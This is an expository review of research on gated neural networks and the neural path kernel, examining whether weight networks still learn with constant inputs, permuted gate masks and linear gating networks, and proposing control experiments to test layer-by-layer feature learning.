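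The proof bounds the variance of the leftover by a multiple of $d^3/w$. For the MNIST network with five layers of weights and 128 units per hidden layer, $d^3/w$ is $125/128$, or almost 1, so the theorem guarantees very little at the size the experiments used. The gates need not come from an infinitely wide network, because the same formula holds in the limit if one copies each gate of an ordinary gating network many times and applies the copies to an ever wider weight network.

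The independence assumption also fails for ordinary ReLU networks, where the same weights determine both the gates and the values. Lakshminarayanan and Singh tested whether this matters by initializing the weight network with the same weights that had produced the random gates. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 67.08%, compared with 67.09% for independent initial weights.

If a network's gates store what it learns, the NPK should become better suited to the task during training. This was tested by training a fully connected network to tell the digit 4 from the digit 7 and tracking a standard measure of how hard it is to fit the correct labels with the NPK. The measure fell during training. Since the pixel term $\langle x, x' \rangle$ does not change, the improvement must have come from the overlap.

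### Why the product has no order but still needs depth

The overlap has a simpler form, which Lakshminarayanan and Singh pointed out in 2021. A path from a given input number goes through one unit in each hidden layer, and it is active for both inputs only if every one of those units is on for both. Suppose two images share 3 active gates in the first hidden layer, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. A shared path can then use any of 3 units, followed by any of 2, followed by any of 4, so there are $3 \times 2 \times 4 = 24$ of them. In general, if $m_l$ is the number of gates in hidden layer $l$ that are on for both inputs,

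$$\text{overlap}(x, x') = m_1 \times m_2 \times \cdots \times m_{d-1}$$

Each layer of gates contributes one factor, and the order of the factors makes no difference. Applying the masks to the weight network in the order third, first, second gives a count of $4 \times 3 \times 2$, which is still 24. But the number of layers strongly affects the overlap. Dividing the overlap by its value for two identical images allows networks of different sizes to be compared. If two images have equally many active gates in each of four hidden layers and share half of them in every layer, the normalised product is $0.5^4 = 0.0625$, whereas an average over the layers would be 0.5.

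| Active gates shared in each layer | Average over layers | Product over 4 layers | Product over 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.656 | 0.185 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.000015 |

The more similar pair's average is 1.8 times that of the less similar pair. Its product is 10.5 times as high with four layers and about 12,000 times as high with sixteen. A deep weight network therefore separates images that a shallow one would treat as much alike. Lakshminarayanan and Singh note that feeding all the gates to a linear model as one long list would give a sum over layers, not a product. The masks have to act one after another to give the product. This position is unusual in the dispute over layers because it makes depth essential but order irrelevant.

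They had already tested the benefit of depth in 2020, on a pure memorisation task. The network had to learn 200 random numbers from an input that was always 1, and each number had its own random, fixed pattern of gates, half of them on. Any two patterns therefore share about half of their active gates, as in the calculation above. In theory, adding layers makes the patterns more distinct and training faster. In the experiment, training sped up with depth until the network had 8 layers of weights at a width of 25, and 12 at a width of 500. Adding more layers slowed training, because in deep, narrow networks the actual kernel deviates too far from its average. The task involves no new examples, so it tests how depth affects the speed of fitting, not generalisation.

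### What the theory predicts

The product form leads to two predictions about the weight network, which later experiments on permuted gates and constant inputs test.

Permuting the layers of gates before training should not affect how well a fully connected weight network learns. This prediction is exact at infinite width, because the permutation changes neither the product nor the pixel term, so the NTK stays the same. The prediction applies only to the order in which the weight network receives the gates. The gating network still computes them in the original order, and rearranging its own layers would produce different gates.

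The prediction for a constant input is less precise. If every image becomes a vector of ones in the weight network, $\langle x, x' \rangle$ turns into the number of inputs, $d_{\text{in}}$, which is the same for every pair of images:

$$\text{NPK}(x, x') = d_{\text{in}} \times m_1 \times m_2 \times \cdots \times m_{d-1}$$

The constant input removes the input term from the kernel. As in the worked example, the image now acts only through the gates, so the network can still tell apart images that switch on different gates. Unlike permuting the layers, this changes the kernel. Lakshminarayanan and Singh call the impact minor, but that does not follow from the formula alone. Accuracy would fall if the input term held useful information that the gates lacked.

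Even the prediction about order is no longer exact for convolutional networks, which all the CIFAR-10 experiments used. In these networks, a path can move only a short distance across the image from one layer to the next, so the number of shared paths depends on where the shared gates are. Suppose two images share active gates only at position 1 in the first layer, position 2 in the second and position 3 in the third, and each unit receives input only from its own position and the ones next to it. Shared paths can run from 1 to 2 to 3. If the second and third masks are swapped, a path would have to jump from 1 to 3, so no shared path remains.

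For convolutional networks with global average pooling, Lakshminarayanan and Singh proved a weaker result. Their kernel compares one image with every shifted copy of the other, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the opposite edge, so shifting an image does not change its similarity to others. Permuting the masks preserves this symmetry, and they argue that it also preserves the correlation between the gates of similar images. But a kernel can keep both properties and still take different values, so experiments are needed to test whether a convolutional network learns as well with its masks in another order.

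## What happens when the weights are trained on a constant input with the gates in permuted order?

The kernel's product form predicts that a weight network should learn about equally well with its gates in a different order, and perhaps also with every image replaced by the same vector of ones. Lakshminarayanan and Singh tested both predictions in 2021 on a small convolutional network. In 2022, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues repeated the tests on deeper networks and with gates learned in advance. Accuracy hardly changed in any of these experiments.

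### What moves and what stays in place

In both papers, permuting or shuffling layers means reordering only the masks of gates. The gating network stays intact. Suppose there are four hidden layers and the chosen order is 3, 1, 4, 2. The gating network computes the masks $G_1$, $G_2$, $G_3$ and $G_4$ in the usual way, with each layer taking the previous layer's output as its input. The first hidden layer of the weight network then multiplies its sums by $G_3$, the second by $G_1$, the third by $G_4$ and the fourth by $G_2$.

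The experimenters chose an order for the gates before training and used the same order in testing. They did not need to reorder the weight network's own hidden layers, because these are initialized randomly and so are interchangeable before training.

A mask has one gate for each unit, so it fits only a layer of the same shape, which limited the possible orders. The small networks had four hidden layers of equal width, with 128 units each for MNIST and 128 feature maps each for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network ended in global average pooling and an output layer. Four masks can be arranged in $4! = 24$ orders, and the experimenters trained one network for each of the 23 orders other than the original and averaged the results. They chose such a small network, which reaches only about 80% on CIFAR-10, because it let them try every order.

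The larger networks were VGG-16 and ResNet-110, a residual network with 110 layers. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers in five groups, with 64, 128, 256, 512 and 512 feature maps and two or three layers per group. ResNet-110 has three groups of 36 layers, with 16, 32 and 64 maps. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried only one new order, reversing the masks within each group. In the ResNet, this moves the first mask of each group 35 layers later. In VGG, no mask moves more than two places, and the middle mask of each three-layer group does not move, so VGG is a much milder test of order than its depth suggests.

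### What the constant input removes

Replacing the image with a vector of ones also reduces the weight network's effective number of parameters. In the MNIST network, each unit in the first hidden layer has 784 incoming weights. If all the inputs are 1, the unit's sum is the total of those weights, so they act as a single weight. The first layer's 100,352 weights therefore act as only 128, and the weight network loses about two thirds of its adjustable parameters.

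In a convolutional network, the constant input is an image whose pixels all equal 1. Ignoring edge effects, a filter whose weights add up to 0.7 outputs 0.7 everywhere. The mask changes this to 0 wherever the gate is off, so the feature map is the gate pattern multiplied by one learned number. All later layers work from these scaled gate patterns and from further masks.

Any accuracy such a network achieves above the 10% expected from random guessing on CIFAR-10 therefore depends on information that the gating network extracted from the image.

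### The results

The table shows test accuracy in per cent, either with pre-trained gates or with both halves trained together. The last column gives the largest spread of any figure in the row, in percentage points. The spread is across the 23 orders for the four-layer networks with permuted gates, and across repeated runs for everything else. Most of the other figures are averages over five runs, and the ResNet figures are averages over three. The CIFAR-100 row comes from the 2021 paper and the rest from the 2022 paper.

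| Network and data | Gates | Ordinary network | Gated network | Constant input | Permuted gates | Both changes | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, MNIST | pre-trained | 98.5 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 0.1 |
| Four layers, CIFAR-10 | pre-trained | 80.4 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 79.3 | 0.3 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | pre-trained | 93.6 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 0.2 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | pre-trained | 94.0 | 93.8 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 0.3 |
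| Four layers, MNIST | together | 98.5 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.2 | 0.1 |
| Four layers, CIFAR-10 | together | 80.4 | 77.2 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 0.6 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | together | 93.6 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | together | 94.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
| Four layers, CIFAR-100 | together | 51.8 | 47.4 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 49.2 | 0.9 |

The gated network is the right baseline for the constant-input and permuted-gate experiments, because splitting a network into two halves already lowers accuracy. For the four-layer network on CIFAR-10, the split lowers accuracy by 1.4 points with pre-trained gates and by 3.2 points when both halves learn together.

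Against that baseline, the constant input lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 points in any row. Lakshminarayanan and Singh also tried it with the two large networks on CIFAR-100, training both halves together. VGG-16 reached 70.5% with the constant input and 70.3% with the image, and ResNet-110 reached 70.8% with either. The constant-input result is the more surprising of the two, because removing the input term changes the kernel and could have lowered accuracy. Evidently the gates already contain whatever the weight network could have used from the pixels.

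Permuting the gates does no harm on average in the four-layer networks. The papers do not give a separate score for each order, but with pre-trained gates and a constant input, the average score on CIFAR-10 was 79.3%, with a spread of 0.3 points across orders. If that spread is a standard deviation, none of the 23 orders, including a complete reversal, can have scored more than about 1.6 points below the average.

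ResNet-110 is a partial exception. Reversing its masks lowers accuracy by 0.3 or 0.4 points in all four comparisons, whether the input is the image or all ones, and with either way of training. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe the permutations as causing no significant loss, which is fair when the loss is 30 or 40 more mistakes on 10,000 test images. But such a consistent drop is probably not chance. In theory there should be no drop, at least for infinitely wide residual networks with fully connected blocks. The NPK of such a network is a sum with one kernel for each choice of blocks to enter or skip, and exchanging the masks of whole blocks only rearranges the sum.

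The CIFAR-100 row also departs from the prediction that order has no effect, but in the opposite direction. Permuted networks scored 1.0 points higher than unpermuted ones with the image as input, and 1.9 points higher with ones as input. Their scores varied by 0.8 or 0.9 points from order to order, compared with 0.2 points between repeated runs of the original order, so some orders seem to work better than others for this network. If the weight network had to receive simple features before complex ones, the original order should have been among the best, but it scored below average.

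When the gating and weight networks are trained together, gradients reach the gating network through the weight network, so the gates can adapt to their permuted positions. Pre-trained gates stay fixed, even though they were learned in an ordinary network with its layers in the usual order. The results with pre-trained gates are therefore the stronger evidence that the weights do not need the original order. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reported both sets of results for a different reason, to show that their findings did not depend on training the gates in advance.

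### Images of the hidden layers

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also compared the hidden-layer outputs of three gated networks for the same picture. Each network had four convolutional layers with 128 feature maps, and all three used the same gating network. The first weight network received the picture, with the masks in their original order. The second received an input of all ones, also with the masks in their original order. The third received all ones with the masks permuted. The comparison shows the first two feature maps of every hidden layer in each weight network and in the gating network.

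In an ordinary image network, people look at such maps to see what a layer has detected. With a constant input, the first layer's maps can only be scaled copies of gate patterns, as explained above. If the masks are also permuted, the first layer's patterns can come from a deep layer of the gating network, and an early layer's patterns may appear near the output. The sequence of maps therefore differs between weight networks, although the three kinds of network classify about equally well.

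Lakshminarayanan and colleagues conclude from this that visually meaningful hidden-layer images are not an inherent property of a trained weight network, and that it makes no sense to look for them there. The evidence works well as an illustration, though it covers only 8 of the 512 feature maps in each network. The conclusion does not need more, because first-layer maps computed from a constant input must differ from those computed from the picture.

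### Why a large drop seemed likely

The two experiments belong together because each rules out a different defence of the layer picture. Lakshminarayanan and Singh begin with a normal gated network, where the weight network receives the image. Replacing that image with a constant input leaves no edges to find, so a supporter of the layer picture can no longer say that the first layer finds edges in the pixels, the next layer combines them, and so on, whatever the gates do.

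Permuting the masks also removes the layered order of the gates, which the supporter could otherwise use to explain the result. With the gates in their original order, the weight network might receive simple patterns in its first mask and more complex ones in later masks, and build its own features from those. After permutation, the first layer may receive the most complex patterns and the last layer the simplest. If the weight network's accuracy depended on building complex features out of simple ones in successive layers, it should fall sharply when the masks are permuted, but it does not.

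Lakshminarayanan and Singh also consider whether the networks' capacity could explain the results, and reject this explanation without going into detail. Zhang and colleagues had shown in 2016 that deep networks are flexible enough to memorise images with random labels, so a large network might be able to learn under almost any conditions. But memorising random labels doesn't help with new images, and every figure in the table is for images the network had not trained on.

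### What Lakshminarayanan and colleagues infer

In 2021 they mainly inferred that the weight network learns path by path. It needed neither the image's pixels nor the original order of the gates. In every version, the network still has a set of paths that open for some images and close for others, and each path has a weight product that training can adjust.

In 2022 they focused more on interpretation. They argued that if the same gates lead to the same accuracy with very different hidden layers in the weight network, those layers are the wrong place to look for what the system has learned. They still regarded the weight network as crucial for accuracy, and called its role *dual lifting*. In the MNIST network, dual lifting turns 512 gates into a pattern of open and closed routes, with 268 million possible routes to each output, and assigns a value to each route.

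The experiments support the advice about interpretation well for weight networks. The learning claim goes further than the evidence, since the results also fit a weight network that learns in layers but can do so with its masks in any order. Both inferences concern only the weight network. The gating network still received the image and computed its gates layer by layer, and the main objections to the experiments start from this fact. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues next asked whether the gating network could do without its ReLUs.

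### Later uses and replications

The constant input began as a surprising test condition and soon became a standard part of the design. Lorik and colleagues used it in most of their illustrations because it makes each path contribute a fixed amount wherever it is active, rather than one that varies with the input. They compared image and constant inputs on CIFAR-10, using a linear gating network and five convolutional layers of 26 feature maps. Test accuracy was 73.2% with the image and 72.2% with an input of all ones, and training accuracy was 85.3% and 84.9%, respectively. They describe the two versions as indistinguishable on most datasets. They report no spread for these accuracies, so the one-point difference in test accuracy could be noise or a small real drop.

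In *Deep Networks Learn Features from Local Discontinuities in the Label Function*, Banerjee, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025) replaced the first layer of weights with a learned vector containing one number per unit, so their weight network never receives the data. This simplifies the constant-input network, whose first layer receives only ones and therefore also produces one number per unit. The output is the sum of one fixed value for each path that is active for the input.

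On 20 datasets of tabular records, such as census and credit data, this network was more accurate than an ordinary ReLU network on 18, equally accurate on one and less accurate on one. These results are evidence that the design is competitive. They do not provide a new measurement of how much the constant input reduces accuracy, because the study did not include a version whose weight network received the data.

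One of its variants comes much closer to path-by-path learning than the original experiments did. Banerjee and colleagues replaced the weight network with a table that holds a separate adjustable value for every route. The table has no layers, and changing one route's value doesn't affect the others. It grows so quickly that they could use only three or four layers of 10 or 20 units, since four layers of 20 require 160,000 values. Even so, the variant came within two points of the layered version on 18 of the 20 datasets, though it was rarely equal and never better. On two of three artificial tasks, where the correct labels came from a decision tree, it did better than the layered version, with 98.4% against 96.1% and 95.8% against 94.3%. This suggests that a gated network can learn well when its values change route by route. The result doesn't show that an ordinary weight network, whose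 routes share weights, learns in the same way.

Banerjee and colleagues still give layers a role, which in their view is mainly to provide context for one another's gates. A gate matters only for inputs that also switch on the other gates along its path, so each layer narrows the set of inputs that another layer has to distinguish between. This account requires several layers but not a particular order, which is consistent with the permutation results.

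All of this later work comes from groups that include Lakshminarayanan, and none of it appears to repeat the permutation test. As of December 2026, no independent team seems to have published a replication of either experiment. Anyone who attempts one with the larger networks will have to resolve a discrepancy in the 2022 paper, which lists a training schedule of 64,000 steps (about 164 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images) but also says that training lasted 32 passes. Training for only 32 passes would have ended before the first scheduled cut in the learning rate.

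## What do the constant-input and permutation results fail to establish?

The experiments show that a weight network can learn without the image's pixels as input, and that it can learn with its masks in many different orders. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues make a much larger claim when they use these results to challenge the usual interpretation of deep networks in general.

There is very little public criticism of that step. NeurIPS published four reviews of the 2020 paper by Lakshminarayanan and Singh, which predates both experiments, and some of the reviewers' questions also apply to the later work. In its summary, the conference called the paper well received and asked for a better explanation of its experiments. The 2021 and 2022 papers seem to have no public reviews, so most objections have to be worked out from the experimental designs.

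### The gating network still sees the image

Even with a constant input and permuted masks, the weight network gets its masks from a network that processed the image in the usual order. With pre-trained gates, that network is already a good classifier. The four-layer network for CIFAR-10 averages each of the 128 feature maps in its last hidden layer and computes its answer from weighted sums of the averages. The fourth mask records where those maps are positive. Whichever layer receives that mask, the weight network therefore gets an on/off version of the maps from which the gating network computes its answer. It could score well by passing this mask on to the output, with its other layers doing little more than carrying the signal. It would have to spread each signal over so many units that it hardly matters which of them the other masks switch off, which is plausible with 128 maps per layer.

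In 2021 Lakshminarayanan and Singh answered the related objection that the gates still come layer by layer. They argued that one can destroy this arrangement as long as the correlation of the gates is preserved. But their reply applies only to the weight network. The permutation leaves the gating network intact, so that network could still have built its features in layers.

A NeurIPS reviewer asked Lakshminarayanan and Singh whether learning the gates was just ordinary feature learning, measured in another way. They answer in the published paper that all the finite networks in their comparison learn hidden features in the ordinary sense, even those with random fixed gates, but those with learned gates do much better. The reviewer accepted that standard feature learning alone could not explain the difference. The question still matters for the dispute over layers, because a gate is on exactly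 when a hidden unit's sum is positive, so learning the third layer's gates means learning the third layer's features, rounded to on or off.

The kernel theory makes this problem worse. Banerjee and colleagues note in slides for a 2025 conference talk that kernel models with fixed features do no feature learning. The prediction that layer order is irrelevant comes from treating the weight network, with its gates frozen, as such a model. If the theory is right, the experiment leaves the feature-learning half of the system alone and permutes only the other half.

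### A counterexample: XOR

A system can pass both tests and still build its answer in layers, as a small example (not taken from the papers) shows. The task is XOR, which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

No single gate on a weighted sum of the inputs can compute XOR. Suppose the gate is on exactly when $ax_1 + bx_2 + c$ is positive. It has to be on for $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so $a + c$ and $b + c$ are both positive, and so is their sum, $a + b + 2c$. But it has to be off for $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so neither $c$ nor $a + b + c$ is positive, and their sum, which is also $a + b + 2c$, can't be positive either, which is a contradiction.

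Two layers are enough. The first computes

$$h = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad k = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

and a unit in the second has the sum $z = h - 2k - 0.5$.

| Input | $h$ | $k$ | $z$ | Gate of $h$ | Gate of $k$ | Gate of $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | off | off | off |
| (0,1) or (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | on | off | on |
| (1,1) | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | on | on | off |

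The gate of $z$ is on exactly when the answer is 1, and an ordinary ReLU network with the output $2\,\text{ReLU}(z)$ computes XOR. Its second layer needs the specific results of its first layer. If we delete $k$, the gate of $z$ is also on for $(1,1)$, and the network computes OR instead.

Suppose this network supplies the gates for a separate weight network. To make the two masks the same size, we add one unit to the first layer and two to the second, each with a constant sum of 1, so their gates are always on. The first mask holds the gates of $h$, $k$ and one constant unit, and the second holds the XOR gate and the gates of two constant units.

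A weight network with a constant input of 1 can compute XOR with the masks in either order. In the original order, every connection on the route through the third unit of the first hidden layer and the first unit of the second has a weight of 1, and all the others have a weight of 0. This route crosses an always-on gate and then the XOR gate, so the output is $1 \times 1 \times \text{XOR}$. With the masks exchanged, a route through the first unit of the first hidden layer and the third unit of the second crosses the same gates in the opposite order, and the output is again XOR. A wide enough weight network would also learn the task in either order, because the NPK of these masks is the same in both and can fit all four answers.

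This system therefore gets every answer right with a constant input and with permuted masks, but only because a gating network first computed XOR in two layers that have to run in order. So passing both tests doesn't rule out layer-by-layer computation. The example doesn't show that networks trained on photographs work this way. In those networks, the answer is probably spread much more widely across the gates, and the weight network may need substantial computation to combine their information.

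### Learning in any order is different from ignoring order

The experimenters chose each order before training, so every weight network could fit its weights to the order it got. In the XOR example, if we exchange the masks of the weight network trained on the original order but keep its weights, its one working route crosses an always-on gate and the gate of $h$. The network then computes OR instead of XOR and gets $(1,1)$ wrong.

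The theory behind the permutation experiment leads one to expect the same thing in large networks, though neither paper draws this consequence. A very wide weight network compares a new image $x$ with each training image $x'$ through the NPK, whose factor for hidden layer $l$ can be written as $\langle G_l(x), G_l(x') \rangle$. If someone permutes the masks after training, the stored weights still reflect the old positions. The comparison becomes

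$$\langle x, x' \rangle \prod_{l=1}^{d-1} \langle G_{\pi(l)}(x),\, G_l(x') \rangle$$

where $\pi(l)$ is the mask that now acts in layer $l$. One factor might match the third mask of the new image against the first mask of the training image, gate by gate. Gate 17 in one mask has nothing to do with gate 17 in the other. If half of 128 gates are on in each mask, two unrelated masks share about 32 active gates, more or less whatever the images show. The comparison then says little about which class the new image belongs to, and accuracy should fall steeply. So the theory makes the learning problem independent of order, while each trained network depends heavily on the order in which it learned.

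Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' theorem that the kernel of a residual network is a sum over sub-networks does not cover the removal of layers from an ordinary trained network. They suggest it can be seen as a theoretical justification for the finding by Veit and colleagues that single layers can be removed from a trained residual network with little effect. But the theorem describes how a weight network learns when its gates are fixed. Veit and colleagues removed blocks from finished, ordinary networks, where a missing block changes the input to every later block and can therefore flip gates in those blocks.

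### What the theorem assumes

The equality between the NTK and the NPK requires infinite width and initial weights that are independent of the gates. A NeurIPS reviewer of Lakshminarayanan and Singh's paper objected that the independence assumption "does not correspond to how ReLU networks are trained in practice". The reviewer also thought it rather obvious that active sub-networks are fundamental, since they distinguish a ReLU network from a linear one, and asked what the theorem added under such a strong assumption.

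In the published paper, Lakshminarayanan and Singh defend the assumption by arguing that training a very wide network changes its activations only by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{w}$. Treating the gates as fixed is then a mild assumption, and independent weights are a natural choice. The reviewer was satisfied and raised the score.

This defence works for infinitely wide networks, where the assumption is mild. It fits badly with the same paper's main experimental finding, a 13-point gap on CIFAR-10 between random fixed gates and an ordinary network, because that gap cannot arise at infinite width.

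The problem is more serious in some experiments than in others. With pre-trained gates, the gates are fixed and the weights start out independent of them, so the test departs from the theorem's assumptions only in using networks of finite width. When the weight and gating networks learn together, the kernel that governs training has two parts, one from each network's weights. Lakshminarayanan and Singh compared the two parts on 100 handwritten digits and found that they were similar in scale. The theorem describes only the weight network's part, so it leaves out a large share of the learning.

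The 2020 check started the weight network from the same weights that had produced its gates, but those gates were random and stayed frozen. It therefore could not detect any dependence between weights and gates that builds up while an ordinary ReLU network trains, when each update to a weight changes a value and may also flip a gate.

The permutation experiment cannot be run on an ordinary network, because it has no separate masks to move. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues extend their conclusions to ordinary networks by describing them as gated networks whose two halves are "one and the same". This description is fair for the path sum, which holds for both kinds of network. It does not show that layer order is also unimportant in ordinary networks, because moving a layer there also moves the computation of its gates.

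### How much of the order the large networks kept

The experimenters tested the four-layer networks in every order, but one would expect these networks to have the least hierarchy. In VGG-16 and ResNet-110, they swapped masks only within their groups.

One can measure the disruption by counting the pairs of masks whose relative order changed. A complete reversal would change every pair. VGG-16 has 13 masks and so 78 pairs, and reversing the masks within groups of two, two, three, three and three changes the order of only 11 pairs, or 14%. In ResNet-110, reversing the masks within three groups of 36 changes 1,890 of 5,778 pairs, or 33%.

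In both networks, all masks from the first group still came before all masks from the second, and so on. A supporter of the layer picture would care most about this order between groups. The early groups work on a fine grid and the late ones on a coarse grid, so if layers detect edges, then parts, then objects, much of that progression should take place between groups. The results for large networks therefore provide some evidence about order within a group and almost none about the order of the groups.

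This design was chosen because a mask has to fit its layer. To avoid that constraint, one could train a deep network with the same width and resolution throughout, then reverse the order of all its masks. Or one could resize the masks, for example by merging neighbouring gates when a mask moves to a coarser grid. Resizing would discard some information and require a control with resized masks in their original order.

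### Equal accuracy and spare capacity

Two networks with the same accuracy need not work in the same way. In the XOR example, a second weight network can solve the task without using the XOR gate. In the first mask, the gate of $h$ computes OR and the gate of $k$ computes AND, and XOR is OR minus AND. The network can therefore subtract the gate of $k$ from the gate of $h$ and route everything through always-on gates in the other layer. Like the first solution, this works in either order. The first network uses the XOR gate directly and the second computes XOR from two simpler features, yet both classify all four inputs correctly.

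The same could be true of the image networks. Two networks that each classify 79% of the test images correctly might be right about the same images, or they might both be right about as few as 58% of the test images. Neither the 2021 nor the 2022 paper compares individual answers. A useful first step would be to measure how often a permuted and an unpermuted network disagree, and compare this with how often two unpermuted networks disagree when they started from different random weights.

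The MNIST results are weak evidence because random fixed gates alone came within about two points of an ordinary network. A reviewer of Lakshminarayanan and Singh's paper called the differences between the training methods marginal and asked what they meant. That complaint is reasonable for MNIST but not for CIFAR-10, where the gap is more than six times as large.

The results also do not rule out capacity as part of the explanation. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues are right that the ability to fit random labels does not explain accuracy on new images. But if the gates already contain most of the answer, a flexible enough network may learn to extract it from almost any arrangement. The weight network for MNIST has about 50,600 effective weights when its input is constant, about ten times the 5,120 that a linear classifier needs to map all 512 gates to the ten classes. This gives it plenty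 of room to adapt to an awkward order.

Both this explanation and the path theory predict that accuracy will survive the permutation, so that result cannot decide between them. Shrinking the weight network might help to distinguish them. An experimenter could keep, say, 16 of the 128 gates in each mask and repeat all 24 orders. If order matters only when capacity is scarce, some orders should then give lower accuracy than others. The path theory cannot give a firm prediction for such narrow networks, so finding no difference between orders would be more informative than finding one, since the lack of a difference would be hard to attribute to spare capacity.

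### Controls that would discriminate

Four further experiments, all feasible with the four-layer network, could distinguish between the explanations. Neither the 2021 nor the 2022 paper reports any of them.

Suppose a trained weight network with a constant input receives its first three masks from a photograph of a cat and its fourth from a photograph of a truck. If the output is usually "truck", it depends mostly on the fourth mask. If the output is often neither cat nor truck, the network depends on combinations of gates that normally occur together, as the product form of the kernel suggests. Taking all four masks from the truck photograph provides a check on the procedure, since the masks are the network's only source of information and the output must therefore match the truck's exactly.

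The experimenter should then repeat the exchange in networks trained on permuted masks. If the mask from the gating network's last layer determines the answer wherever it is applied, the weight network is using features that the gating network computed. The XOR example shows how this control can distinguish two solutions that accuracy cannot. In the last row, an output above 0.5 counts as a 1.

| Change to the XOR system | Weight network that reads the XOR gate | Weight network that subtracts AND from OR |
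|---|---|---|
| Constant input | 4 of 4 correct | 4 of 4 correct |
| Masks exchanged before training | 4 of 4 correct | 4 of 4 correct |
| First mask from another input | answer unchanged | answer follows the other input |
| Second mask from another input | answer follows the other input | answer unchanged |
| Masks exchanged after training | 3 of 4 correct | 2 of 4 correct |

One test would be to train a linear classifier on the gates of the four-layer CIFAR-10 network. Its inputs would be 512 numbers, one per feature map, each giving the share of positions at which the gate is on. Separate classifiers would use the 128 numbers from each mask alone. If the fourth mask alone gives close to the weight network's 79%, the permutation experiment was an easy test, because any network that can pass a mask along would succeed. If all four masks together fall well short, the weight network must be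 combining gates in a way that a weighted sum can't. Lakshminarayanan and Singh give a theoretical reason to expect a shortfall: listing the gates side by side adds the layers' similarities instead of multiplying them.

The readout has to use the gates themselves rather than whole paths. *Tensor Switching Networks* describes a design that copies the entire input vector to different places in a much larger representation, depending on which hidden units are active. A linear readout of that representation can compute highly expressive functions like those deep networks compute. A linear classifier on path features would therefore be powerful in its own right, so its success would not show that the gates had made the task easy.

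Swapping masks after training directly tests whether a trained weight network depends on the order of its layers. But exchanging two masks also pairs each unit with an unrelated gate, so accuracy could collapse even if layer order were irrelevant. A control experiment should therefore scramble the gates within single masks, leaving the layers in order, to see whether accuracy falls as much.

The permutation experiment would be cleaner in a residual weight network. All blocks in a group add their results to the same running vector, so one can move a whole block with its weights and masks together. Every unit then keeps its own gate, and the gates do not change because the gating network remains intact. In an ordinary residual network, the same move also alters the gates of later blocks. The difference in damage between the two cases would show how much of a network's dependence on order comes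 from its gates.

Another experiment would permute the layers of the gating network itself. This has to happen after training, because the layers of an untrained network are random and interchangeable. In the four-layer network, the second, third and fourth layers have the same shape, so they can be swapped. The experimenter would compute new masks with the rearranged gating network and train a fresh weight network on them, so that the weights can adapt. The right baseline is a network with random fixed gates, which reached 67% on CIFAR-10 in the similar architecture of 2020. If the new masks do no better than random ones, the useful information in the gates depended on the order of the gating network's layers. This outcome is more likely, given that a trained VGG network fell to chance accuracy when Veit and colleagues deleted any one of its layers. If accuracy stayed near 79%, that would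 be strong evidence against the layer-by-layer view, because the permutation result would then also cover the half of the system that receives the image.

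## Does the gating network need to build features layer by layer?

The constant-input and permutation experiments left the gating network intact, so it could still be building features layer by layer. To test whether such features matter, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021) introduced the deep linearly gated network (DLGN), whose gating network cannot build them because it has no ReLUs. Its layers only compute weighted sums, so together they are equivalent to a single layer. The weight network works as before, usually with a constant input.

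### Gates that test the input directly

If $W_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$ in the gating network, the sums in that layer are

$$\eta_l(x) = W_l W_{l-1} \cdots W_1\, x = V_l\, x$$

Each gate, however deep, is therefore on exactly when one weighted sum of the original input is positive. The inputs that turn it on form a *half-space*, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A path through $L$ hidden layers is active where its $L$ gates' half-spaces overlap. This region is always convex, so it has no gaps or dents, whereas a path in a ReLU network can be active on two separate regions of the input space.

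No single half-space gate can compute XOR, but two gates on the same path can. Let gate A be on when $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$ is positive and gate B when $1.5 - x_1 - x_2$ is positive. A is off only for $(0,0)$ and B only for $(1,1)$, so a path that crosses both is active exactly when the answer is 1. The gates can come in either order because neither depends on the other's output. The weight network still needs two hidden layers because it multiplies the two gates along the path.

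Lakshminarayanan and Singh repeated the constant-input and permutation tests on a four-layer DLGN and again found no significant loss. The objection that the gates carry layered features does not apply to this version, whose gates are linear. The remaining question is how much using linear gates reduces accuracy.

### How accurate linear gates are

The table gives test accuracy in per cent for VGG-16 and ResNet-110. In every gated network, the gating and weight networks were trained together, and the weight network received a constant input. The CIFAR-100 figures for ReLU gates come from the 2021 paper, and the rest come from the 2022 paper by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues.

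| | VGG, CIFAR-10 | VGG, CIFAR-100 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 93.6 | 73.4 | 94.0 | 72.7 |
| ReLU gates | 93.0 | 70.5 | 93.3 | 70.8 |
| Linear gates with max-pooling | 92.1 | 69.1 | 89.5 | 66.9 |
| Linear gates | 87.0 | 61.5 | 87.9 | 62.5 |
| Gates from separate shallow linear maps | 84.9 | 56.3 | 80.1 | 49.8 |
| Linear network with max-pooling, no gates | 88.3 | 61.8 | 84.6 | 57.0 |
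| Linear network, no gates | 37.8 | 15.4 | 38.9 | 16.9 |

The row for shallow maps is the strongest evidence in the table against a strict layer-by-layer account. In this setup, each layer of the weight network gets its gates from its own single linear map of the image, so the gating network has no depth. The VGG version still classifies 84.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 62.2% for an ordinary ReLU network with a single hidden layer of 512 feature maps.

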